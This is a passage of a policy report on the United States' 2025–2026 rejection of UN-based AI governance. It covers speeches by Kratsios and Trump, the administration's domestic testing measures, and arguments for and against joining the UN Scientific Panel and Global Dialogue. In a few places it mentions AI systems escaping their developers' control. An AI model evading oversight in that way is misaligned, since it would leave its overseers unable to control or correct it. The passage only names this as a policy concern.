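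Two months later Kratsios told the Security Council that concern with existential risk was an ideological fixation. His remark is consistent with the Action Plan if he meant "existential risk" in the strict sense, because the plan is about weapons and hackers. But he did not draw that distinction, and many listeners probably thought the government was dismissing every grave danger.

In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios objected to global governance as a remedy for AI risk, saying AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*.

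In a speech to the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026, Trump ridiculed predictions that AI could "kill us all" and that robots would attack people, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. He also said "we have to be careful" and promised to watch the technology closely through the Department of Justice. RedState's *Trump* (2026), a sympathetic account, quotes the passage at length. Trump's main point was about the race with China. He said that whoever wins AI "wins" and that he would not stifle a technology that might be bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

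In that speech he also said that American government documents would from then on call AI "super intelligence", because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake". *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports the change and Trump's promise to encourage the technology rather than rein it in. An executive order of September 29 directed federal agencies to use the new term but did not change the legal definition of AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

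The US government now uses "superintelligence" to mean all AI, including ordinary chatbots. Researchers use the word for a possible future AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, and much of the debate about extinction concerns AI of that kind. This difference can cause misunderstanding. When American officials reject global control of superintelligence, they are rejecting global control of AI in general. Their use of the word is not an admission that machines have overtaken people or are about to.

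Kratsios told the Council the day after Trump's speech that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme of control, and that the speed of progress was no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures, according to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). He wanted each country to legislate for its own people. He also said his government had worked with the leading laboratories on testing new models, set up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of security flaws, and clarified which existing laws apply to harmful uses. Listing these safety measures suggests that the government sees serious danger in AI.

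Kratsios also argues that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand," as quoted in The Indian Express. He concludes that international bodies should stick to sharing good practice while countries build up their own expertise. Bengio and Barrot agree that people do not fully understand advanced AI, but conclude that governments should act before capabilities advance further. Kratsios's argument is reasonable against detailed rules that could soon be out of date. It is less persuasive against measures meant to improve understanding, such as the Scientific Panel, whose membership his government voted against.

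### What the administration did in 2026

Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to leading AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

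This went further in practice than Biden's order, which had asked developers for test results. The comparison suggests that the speeches at the UN are not a reliable guide to policy at home. It is hard to tell exactly what worried officials because the government has withheld the details. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was refusing in November to release information about the framework.

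On September 29, a week after Trump's speech to the General Assembly, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with the president. The administration has since added deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. In early December it was too soon to say how demanding the audits would be.

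The administration also accepts that some of the danger crosses borders. While planning their incident channel, the American and Chinese governments discussed covering incidents serious enough to affect national security, The Korea Times reports. At the White House in September, Xi Jinping said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

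In November Trump and Xi discussed AI again, in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks includes that agreement.

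### Whether Washington denies the risk or only the remedy

This record may mean that the administration denies catastrophic AI risk. The evidence is mostly in the wording used: Kratsios's phrase in 2025, Trump's ridicule in 2026, and a New Delhi declaration acceptable to Washington that did not contain the word "risk". The administration's refusal to back the second International AI Safety Report is also consistent with this interpretation.

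The other reading is that the administration accepts some catastrophic risks but denies that a world body is the remedy. This fits the Action Plan, the early access to models, the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, the Accord and the incident channel with China. These actions are stronger evidence than speeches because they are burdensome or binding. The reading also fits the 2026 speeches better than the 2025 one, because by 2026 Kratsios was claiming credit for safety measures and aiming his criticism at global structures.

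The second reading fits misuse better, especially cyberattacks and weapons, but it is much less well supported for loss of control. Nearly every American measure with a publicly stated purpose concerns hostile users, security flaws or national security incidents. The audits under the Accord might cover systems that escape their developers' control, but this is unclear from the published deadlines. Trump has treated the idea that AI itself could endanger humanity as a joke, and none of his government's public actions depends on taking it seriously.

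Some of the actions also have a motive unrelated to catastrophe. Export controls keep advanced models away from rivals, and early access lets the government learn what American companies can do before anyone else does. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), a critical account, argues that the administration treats American technological primacy as a matter of national security and can therefore call any slowing of American development dangerous. Trump's statements support this, since the danger he describes most seriously is that another country will win.

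An official who ranks the dangers this way can take a hacked power grid or an engineered pathogen seriously and still think a binding global limit on AI would be worse, because the United States might lose its lead. Evidence that the United States could keep its lead under shared rules, or that the rules would also bind its rivals, would be more relevant to that official's view of the UN than better evidence of catastrophic risk, which might not change the official's mind.

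## The case for staying out

An official can take the dangers of AI seriously and still think an international body would make them worse. The Trump administration's reasons for this view are scattered across the AI Action Plan, Kratsios's speeches and the statements explaining American votes. Several scholars outside the administration had already reached similar conclusions, usually with more careful arguments.

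### The Action Plan's advice

The last of the three parts of *America's AI Action Plan* deals with diplomacy and security, and much of it is about trade. One of its seven headings covers selling American AI to allies, and three cover keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries. Officials are to explore location checks built into chips, control the components of chipmaking machines as well as the machines, and press allies to match American controls, with tariffs as a possible penalty. Two more headings cover testing frontier models for security risks and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

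The remaining section, "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", criticizes the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and others. It says that too many of their efforts have promoted burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct with a cultural agenda, or facial recognition standards that Chinese companies tried to shape. Yet it recommends only that the US use its position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to argue for innovation and American values. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* notes that this seems inconsistent with the administration's hostility to the same bodies.

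The plan gives only weak support for staying out, because a government that follows its advice has to take part. The case for refusing comes mainly from officials' later statements.

### Rules should come from lawmakers whom voters can remove

People should be bound only by rules made by lawmakers who answer to them. Congress answers to American voters, and no international body does. Congress should therefore set the AI rules for Americans, and other countries' legislatures should set them for their own people.

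Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, added that governance has to be local because it serves the needs of particular people. The United States was harsher in its explanation of vote on military AI, calling any attempt to settle AI's future at the UN a "gross violation of national sovereignty". Outside government, Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a Virginia think tank, welcomed the 2025 New York speech. A summary of his article, *Kratsios On AI*, praises the speech as firm notice that the UN will not dictate American AI policy.

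The legal scholar Jeremy Rabkin gave the argument a fuller basis in *Law without Nations?* (2005), which holds that constitutional government depends on sovereign states because citizens need a final authority they can identify and hold to account. Robert Dahl, a prominent theorist of democracy, argued in *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999) that voters already have trouble controlling their own country's foreign policy and would have less control over a distant organization run by bargaining among officials. He wanted countries to weigh this loss of democratic control against the benefits, and he did not conclude that they should stay out.

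The best reply to this objection is that a binding treaty requires a country's consent. If the Senate approves an AI treaty, elected lawmakers have made the decision, and the treaty can include a right to leave. The objection is strong against a body that could impose new rules on a member by majority vote, but no existing AI body can do that.

The principle is also awkward for the United States. Kratsios said in New Delhi that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three-quarters of them live abroad. Those people have no vote for Congress. He says their own governments should legislate for them, which is consistent with the principle. But according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, American officials have also warned the European Union against further AI regulation, even though the EU's AI rules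 came from elected governments and an elected parliament.

Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* objects that Kratsios never explained how sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic that someone started in another country with AI's help. Even if Congress regulated American laboratories strictly, that would not address harms like this, which begin abroad.

### The UN lacks the mandate and the expertise

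International organizations should stick to the jobs their members gave them and are competent to do them. The administration says the UN has neither the mandate nor the competence to govern AI. When the United States voted against appointing the Scientific Panel's members, its representative Lauren Lovelace said that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", AP reports. She told the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

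The UN Charter gives her some support, since it bars the organization from intervening in essentially domestic matters. But it also tells the General Assembly to start studies and make recommendations that promote cooperation in economic, social, cultural, educational and health matters. AI affects all of these, so a panel that summarizes existing AI research falls well within that mandate. A UN office that licensed AI laboratories would require a new treaty.

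The mandate objection also does not explain the American vote against talks on military AI, because peace and security came first on Lovelace's list of core missions. The United States instead said that the resolution risked leading to centralized control over its armed forces.

American governments have taken a broader view of the mandate when it suited them. In 2024 the Biden administration proposed the General Assembly's first AI resolution, which had more than 100 co-sponsors. Harris (2024) said in *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution* that a technology with global impact "requires global action". In September 2025 Trump also offered to lead work on an AI system for verifying the ban on biological weapons and hoped that the UN could play a constructive role, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

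The doubt about competence is more persuasive, at least when applied to diplomats. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank that is not hostile to the UN, observes that many UN procedures date from the age of telegrams. AI models can change substantially between annual meetings, so detailed rules that took years to negotiate could be out of date by the time they take effect.

The same doubt is much weaker against the Scientific Panel, whose members came from more than 2,600 candidates and are mostly AI specialists. Lovelace's complaint that the selection was opaque deserves more sympathy. At the same meeting, even Britain, which welcomed independent science on AI, urged the members to publish how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements. This supports better procedures, but it doesn't show that the United States is better off without the panel.

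Some American "no" votes may have little to do with AI. The United States Mission to the United Nations' *Long Form Explanation of Position* (December 2025) says that the United States voted against a long list of resolutions on other subjects. It did not dispute their aims but objected to the "performative exercise" of passing them. Kratsios made a related complaint in New Delhi when he called some international efforts "purely symbolic".

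### Rivals would write rules that slow the leader

Opponents of joining argue that bodies open to all countries give China and its partners a say over the rules, and that those governments want rules that serve their own interests, including tighter control over their citizens. They also argue that limits on the most advanced AI would hold back the leading country most. They conclude that by joining, the United States would help its rivals catch up and lend legitimacy to their ideas of surveillance. Lovelace said in February that her government would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes may influence.

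The premise about China's aims has support from outside the administration. According to Geopolitical Monitor, Beijing presents itself as a champion of shared governance partly to embed its technology and influence abroad, and the analyst Liza Tobin sees this as part of a systematic effort to reshape international institutions. In a Security Council debate in September 2025, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called on countries to reject the cutting of supply chains and "artificially imposed technological barriers", according to the UN transcript. He was evidently referring to American chip controls. If a UN text adopted his wording, other governments could cite it against those controls, which are one of Washington's main tools for keeping its lead.

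Opponents of joining can also point to the risk that other members will cheat. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons program for years. A country that keeps its promises is at a disadvantage when its rival does not, and AI training may be easier to hide than a weapons factory.

Supporters of joining reply that staying out gives up influence over the rules that worry Washington. Other countries badly need American consent, because an agreement on frontier AI would achieve very little without the country that has most of the leading computing power. The United States could demand major concessions in return, such as a promise to leave export controls alone or inspections that China would also have to accept. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, which is critical of much of the Action Plan, calls the plan's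 intention to counter China inside international bodies "a good and welcome inclusion".

Some rules would slow the leader more than others. A duty to report serious incidents takes up very little of a laboratory's research time, whereas a cap on computing power could make it lose the lead. Trump also told the General Assembly in 2026 that the United States leads China "by a lot", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. If he is right, a small delay would put that lead at less risk than it would in a close race.

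The bargaining reply also has limits, because the United States can lose badly in the General Assembly, as it did in February. It has much more leverage in bodies that decide by consensus or cannot act without American companies. Washington could reasonably welcome talks in such a body and still keep the Assembly away from anything binding.

### Safety rules protect large firms and hold back poor countries

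Testing, paperwork and legal advice cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so they burden small companies most. Global rules would impose that burden everywhere. The largest companies would face fewer competitors, and poorer countries would wait longer for cheap, useful AI. Kratsios said in New Delhi that a focus on "speculative risks" entrenches incumbents and isolates developing countries. His cautionary example was nuclear power, a source of abundance that fear left largely unused for decades.

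Michael Kratsios made a domestic version of the case in the summer of 2025. In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), he said fear drove almost all of the Biden administration's AI policy and called its limits on testing before release "weird" and "arbitrary".

Decent evidence supports the premise about large firms. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by about 15% after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Websites mostly dropped smaller vendors, and the vendor market became about 17% more concentrated, which nobody had intended. The law covered personal data, though, and applied to businesses of every size.

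AI rules can avoid much of the problem by covering only the most powerful models. The EU's systemic risk category does this with a computing threshold far beyond what a small start-up can afford. Such rules may still protect incumbents from the next large challenger, and small firms that are exempt today could cross the threshold later as computing gets cheaper.

The claim about poor countries is harder to defend, partly because of Kratsios's own speech. He said that developing countries face two extra barriers to adopting AI, a shortage of finance and a shortage of technical skill. International safety rules cause neither. He also said that a lack of public trust hinders adoption in the United States, and that policies to safeguard the public are necessary to earn that trust.

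Most developing countries don't seem to want this protection from the UN. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote on the Scientific Panel. The group's members want a bigger role in these bodies, and they see the concentration of AI in a few American and Chinese companies as the greater threat to their access. They may be mistaken about their interests, but anyone who makes this argument on their behalf has to explain why they reject it.

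Washington offers other governments American AI instead of global governance. But Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) points out that governments worried about their independence may prefer open Chinese models, which they can run without a contract with an American provider.

### A body that could stop dangerous AI could also tyrannize

One argument for staying out is that a body able to prevent an AI catastrophe could be worse than the catastrophe. If an AI system could cause a catastrophe from any country, the body would have to know who was training advanced systems everywhere and be able to stop them, including in the United States and China. Whoever controlled the body could use the same surveillance and force for other purposes, and no free country would remain outside to resist or take in refugees.

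Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, has made the best-known recent version of this argument. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, he said that people who fear existential risks usually end up proposing one-world government as the solution. He described a future ruler who takes power by promising "peace and safety" from technological disaster, and identified that ruler with the Antichrist, though the argument does not depend on the theology. Douthat answered that such a ruler might make good use of the technologies Thiel himself was funding.

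Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written a great deal about existential risk, has made the kind of argument Thiel criticized. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he argued that some future invention might make mass destruction easy for small groups, and that civilization could then need extremely thorough policing and effective global governance to survive. He acknowledged that both would carry serious dangers, including despotism.

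The economist Bryan Caplan set out those dangers in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Past totalitarian states had freer neighbors, which showed people a better life and gave dissidents somewhere to go, but a totalitarian world government would have none and might last indefinitely. Caplan therefore considered world government dangerous in itself, even if its founders had good intentions. This is the most serious form of the argument, because a permanent global tyranny would also count as an existential catastrophe.

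Immanuel Kant warned in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a single universal state would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. John Rawls agreed in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), expecting a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil wars. But both wanted international cooperation. Kant proposed a federation of free states that would each keep their own government, and Rawls left room for organizations to regulate cooperation between peoples. Their warnings are about a world state, so they don't support opposition to the Global Dialogue.

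Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) that a global authority over AI would need sweeping surveillance powers and that rival governments would probably refuse to comply anyway. He still favored ongoing communication between countries, developers and professional bodies.

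Kratsios's version is much broader and less developed. He told the Security Council in 2025 that overregulation encourages centralization and so raises the danger that AI will serve "tyranny and conquest", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. In his account, the danger begins with ordinary regulation, well before a world state exists, but he gave no example of safety rules leading a democracy to tyranny.

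One reply is that these powers come in degrees. Nuclear inspectors can visit sites and report what they find, but they command no army and cannot govern a country. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reports that Guterres made a similar point in September 2026, when he reminded the General Assembly that Cold War rivals learned to manage shared existential risks. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles by treaty without giving up their sovereignty.

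Tyranny could also come from a government or company that got far ahead in AI and dominated everyone else without the help of an international body. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Security Council in 2026 that no single actor should dominate AI, Anews reports. A year earlier, Sierra Leone's foreign minister had asked the Council for a global framework to limit the power of a few countries and companies. Someone who fears unchecked power has to compare both dangers, but Thiel and Kratsios concentrate on the danger from international bodies.

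Part of the argument for staying out still holds. Inspectors who can only report cannot stop a determined great power, and a body that could stop one would be frightening. Advocates of strong global enforcement need to explain who would control such a body.

### How far the arguments reach

Officials often state the conclusion more broadly than the arguments support. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) calls efforts to control AI through the UN "or other global bodies" counterproductive. The table shows which kinds of body each argument counts against.

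| Argument | Against a forum or scientific panel | Against a binding body | Specific to the UN? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers should answer to voters | Barely, since it makes no rules | Strongly, if it can bind members without their consent | No |
| Mandate and expertise | Weakly; slow procedures are a fair complaint | Strongly | Yes |
| Rivals would shape the rules | Somewhat, through the wording of texts | Strongly, if rivals can cheat | No, but it spares groups of allies |
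| Rules entrench large firms | Barely | Depends on whom the rules cover | No, national laws can do the same |
| Danger of tyranny | No | Only with worldwide powers of enforcement | No |

Two further claims, if true, would count against every body, even one that only hosts discussions. One is Kratsios's complaint about symbolism. If a forum changes nothing, officials waste their time there. But sending a junior official would limit that waste, so it is hardly a reason to vote against the forum's existence.

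The other claim is that dialogue can lead to governance. Kratsios, who accepts dialogue itself, told the Security Council in 2026 that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". Climate policy is a good precedent for this concern. Governments created the IPCC in 1988 to assess the science, adopted a framework treaty in 1992 and agreed on binding emission targets for rich countries in Kyoto in 1997. The military AI resolutions have also moved in steps, from a report to talks about it.

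But the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, so its targets never bound Americans. A country that joins the early steps can refuse the later ones, though refusing does some diplomatic damage. Klare notes that the military AI talks were to end in a summary by UN officials, which is far less than control over any country's armed forces.

The administration has not ruled out international cooperation on AI. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said in June 2026 that the White House is "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". In the same conversation, reported by Nextgov, he described talks with other countries about coordinating on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, and said the administration had not yet decided how far to take them. Later that month he offered free-market economies a partnership built on what he called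 "innovation sovereignty", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He measures a country's sovereignty by its ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, and thinks countries can have it without building every layer of the technology themselves.

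## The case for joining bodies open to every country

António Guterres, the European Union and most developing countries want to govern AI through bodies that every country can join, and want the United States to take part. Some Americans agree, mostly in universities, think tanks and companies. The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue make no rules, so someone who would never accept a world regulator can still want the United States to take part in both.

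### Why every country should have a seat

A handful of countries and companies build the most capable AI systems, but people can misuse those systems anywhere. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) reports that Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who co-chairs the Scientific Panel with Bengio, said no country can deal with the technology alone. If a criminal abroad used a freely available model to attack an American hospital, the United States would depend on another government to notice, share what it knew and make an arrest.

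This shows that the United States needs foreign help, but not that it needs help from all 192 other UN members, since a few governments have authority over nearly all the frontier laboratories. Universal membership is more useful against dangers that can begin in any country, because the mistakes of the least prepared government can expose everyone to them.

The legitimacy argument is that rules written by a small group of countries will reflect that group's power. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) make this argument in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a New York University paper funded by Norway. They count 118 countries outside the existing international AI initiatives, and cite ITU figures showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centers that other organizations use for AI work, while more than 150 countries have none. Governments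 with little AI of their own expressed the concern more bitterly in the Security Council's 2025 debate. Guyana and Somalia warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria did not want Africa to become a "lab rat" for new technology, the Stimson Center reports.

Kratsios's own point that most users of American AI platforms live abroad supports part of this argument, because a universal forum gives those users' governments one place to question American companies and officials. The forum could also help the companies. Guterres told the Geneva session that incompatible rules raise costs and protect no one, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*.

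But the UN gives equal standing to governments, not to people. Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 50,000 inhabitants, has the same vote as India, and many member governments have never won a fair election. Universal membership makes a rule more acceptable to states without making it democratic. Access to meetings is not fully equal either. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026) reports complaints by African delegates in Geneva that frequent visa refusals keep their experts out of such meetings.

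Supporters also want governments to agree on the evidence before they argue about policy. The European Union's statement in Geneva, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), warns that governments are making major decisions based on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. Guterres said on the release of the Panel's first report that the world "cannot govern what it cannot understand" (United Nations, 2026), though Kratsios uses almost the same words to argue against global governance.

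### How the Scientific Panel works

Under the General Assembly's resolution of August 2025, the Secretary-General had to publish an open call for Panel candidates, and governments could nominate people. The call closed on October 31, 2025, according to Portugal's science foundation, FCT (2025). Applications came from more than 140 countries. Three UN organizations reviewed them: the ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

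Guterres then recommended 40 people, considering their expertise, region, gender and countries' level of technological development. Under the UN General Assembly resolution, he could choose no more than two people with the same nationality or employer, and no UN staff. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their judgment. The Assembly voted on the whole list at once. The members' three-year terms run until February 11, 2029.

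The Panel's members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Seven working groups collect and assess published studies on subjects from the economy to child safety, and the members do no original research. The Panel combines the groups' findings in one report a year and can also publish shorter briefs on single themes. The co-chairs answer governments' questions in the General Assembly up to twice a year.

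The resolution calls for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs interpret this strictly and make no policy recommendations, because they think recommendations would politicize the evidence. Governments do not approve the text of the reports, whereas they approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line.

The first report, a preliminary one written in about six weeks, came out on July 1, 2026. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Ressa told the Geneva session that the preliminary report contained only what the members could agree on, "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The report's main warning was that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's means of controlling them.

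### How the Global Dialogue works

The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session of the Dialogue, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. The 2026 co-chairs, UN ambassadors Rein Tammsaar of Estonia and Egriselda López of El Salvador, spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers and civil society, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that over half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa. The discussions covered AI's opportunities and wider effects, the AI divide, safety, and human rights with human oversight.

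On July 6 Guterres opened the Geneva session with four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Under safety, he asked for common baselines and testing methods for frontier systems. He also proposed that companies pledge to test any AI system that children can use. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, answered the objection about the UN's mandate by quoting the Charter, though she did not name the United States.

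The Panel then presented its report, and plenary discussions on the four themes followed. Strickland spoke for the United States on the second day. According to Richardson, she argued that countries should involve industry in shaping standards because companies often understand AI development better than governments do. Nobody negotiated a text. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the attendance as more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 4,200 people from over 170 countries.

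The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on September 8. They drafted it themselves, and it commits no government to anything.

The second session will take place in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. Its co-chairs, appointed in October, are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Their job is harder than their predecessors' because governments must agree on shared wording for the first time in the process, for the common understandings due that year. Taking part therefore matters more in 2027 than it did in 2026.

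### What American participation would cost and add

| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Money | No fee; existing UN resources and voluntary gifts | No fee; existing UN resources and voluntary gifts |
| Staff | Officials to read the reports and attend up to two question sessions a year | A delegation for up to two days a year, and diplomats for the consultations |
| Obligations | None | None from attending; at most a political commitment if it accepts the 2027 text |

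The United States owes its share of the regular UN budget whether or not it attends, and it already has a diplomatic mission in New York, so staying away saves almost nothing. Participating seriously would probably require a few officials with technical knowledge for part of each year. Backing the Panel would also make it more politically awkward for an administration to dismiss a report it disliked.

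The Panel already has two Americans, the most it allows, and both serve until 2029, so American participation would not add more. The government could contribute money, which the resolution requires donors to give publicly, but evidence would be more valuable. When the Panel presented its report, one of its working group leaders complained that safety checks depend on what developers are willing to show outsiders. Tanner and colleagues note that the American testing center has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The center could publish some of its results for the Panel to use, leaving out details that would help attackers.

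A senior American delegation to the Dialogue could influence the 2027 wording from the start. Other governments would also have more reason to take the result seriously if the country with most of the leading laboratories had agreed to it. Aneja and Gupta have a point that the United States' marginal role in Geneva sent a political signal, though they call it an "absence", which overlooks Strickland's speech. The guests at a July 2026 discussion organized by Tanner and colleagues agreed that American engagement would improve any multilateral forum's chances of progress. They spoke anonymously and already worked on AI cooperation, so their view is informed opinion rather than a measurement. They also doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much that autumn without specific agreements between the United States and China.

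### Whether 193 governments can agree on anything useful

A text that every government can accept is likely to be vague, as supporters admit. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) concedes that the inclusiveness that gives the Dialogue its legitimacy also makes agreement harder.

The September summary records broad agreement but doesn't specify what a laboratory should do. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of convergence: AI offers great promise if people weigh the risks, poorer countries need investment and skills, AI must respect human rights and protect children, and nobody can govern AI alone. The Trump administration would probably dispute parts of the last point, but few governments would dispute the rest.

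Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, are sympathetic to the Dialogue but think more talk is a poor response to harms that researchers documented years ago. They want mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines, and point out that the UN has no authority to impose either.

Supporters can answer that the Panel largely avoids the problem because governments don't approve its findings. They can also propose starting with subjects on which governments already agree. The NYU center singles out the protection of children. Agreement on that subject would not prevent a catastrophe, but governments could use it to learn how to compare test methods and share reports of harm before they turn to harder subjects.

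Supporters tell Washington that joining carries little risk because the forum cannot bind anyone, but some of them hope it will lead to something that can. Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to produce a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" with six annexes for governments to negotiate and carry out, including a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Richardson reports that at a side event in Geneva, Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, called for a pathway toward an AI governance agency. Kratsios fears that dialogue will drift into governance, and some participants do want that. The United States could argue against each later step more effectively from inside the forum, but supporters would be more convincing if they said openly which further steps they want.

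### How independent the Panel is

The governments that created the Panel disagreed about whom it should be independent from. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the Panel and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a compromise in which a separate advisory council would review the experts' annual report and could add notes to it. The final design is closer to what the rich countries wanted, and it gives authoritarian governments less control over the text than an IPCC-style approval process would.

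Nearly everyone wanted the Panel to be independent of technology companies, but Oweke notes that four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. The resolution also left the Panel to set its own working procedures because governments could not agree on them.

The most detailed criticism appeared during the week of the Geneva session. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, made several complaints:

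- The report names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions.
- The Panel has not published its members' interests, although candidates had to disclose them to the UN.
- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes a mandate to document both scientific consensus and disagreement, but readers cannot see where the members disagreed.
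- The report warns that developers test their own systems, then relies heavily on evidence from developers.
- It puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first without explaining why, and some prominent members already worked on those subjects.

Tucker and colleagues, one of whom served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, say that none of this is evidence of capture. They also note that the Panel's secretariat sits in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims. Oweke says governments had specifically not wanted that office in charge of supporting the Panel. The secretariat's placement is a real weakness and gives some support to the American complaint about transparency.

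The Panel's tight schedule does not explain why it has not published its members' interests. Its defenders can fairly say that it had only a few months to set itself up and produce a preliminary report. The IPCC takes six or seven years over an assessment, which would be too slow to be useful for AI. But the World Health Organization discloses its experts' interests before meetings, and the Panel could do the same before its 2027 report.

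The EU strongly supports the Panel and has asked much the same questions. In its *EU Statement* (2026), delivered in June, it asked how the Panel manages members' ties to AI laboratories and how the Panel would report members' disagreements. The Panel can fix some of the faults itself, but others need action by member states and the UN Secretariat, including a standing committee on conflicts of interest and a pooled fund that no single donor controls. An American government worried about bias could press for both and would have European support.

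### Authoritarian governments in the room

China, Russia and Iran have the same standing in the Dialogue as any democracy. Critics fear that these governments will steer it away from subjects that embarrass them. Some evidence supports this concern. Aneja and Gupta found that domestic surveillance was largely missing from the Geneva discussions. They don't blame particular governments for this, and they think the Dialogue was too reluctant to hold anyone responsible, including American companies.

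Equal standing matters less in a forum that takes no votes on policy, and even less in the Panel, where the limit of two members per nationality also applies to China. Democracies can also organize, as the Freedom Online Coalition did when it used the Dialogue to call for safeguards against unlawful surveillance and censorship, according to CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue*. The Coalition is one of the groups that Trump ordered the United States to leave in January. The 2027 negotiations will be a harder test of this defense, because a government that objects to a sentence about surveillance can refuse to agree to the common text.

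### What happens after May 2027

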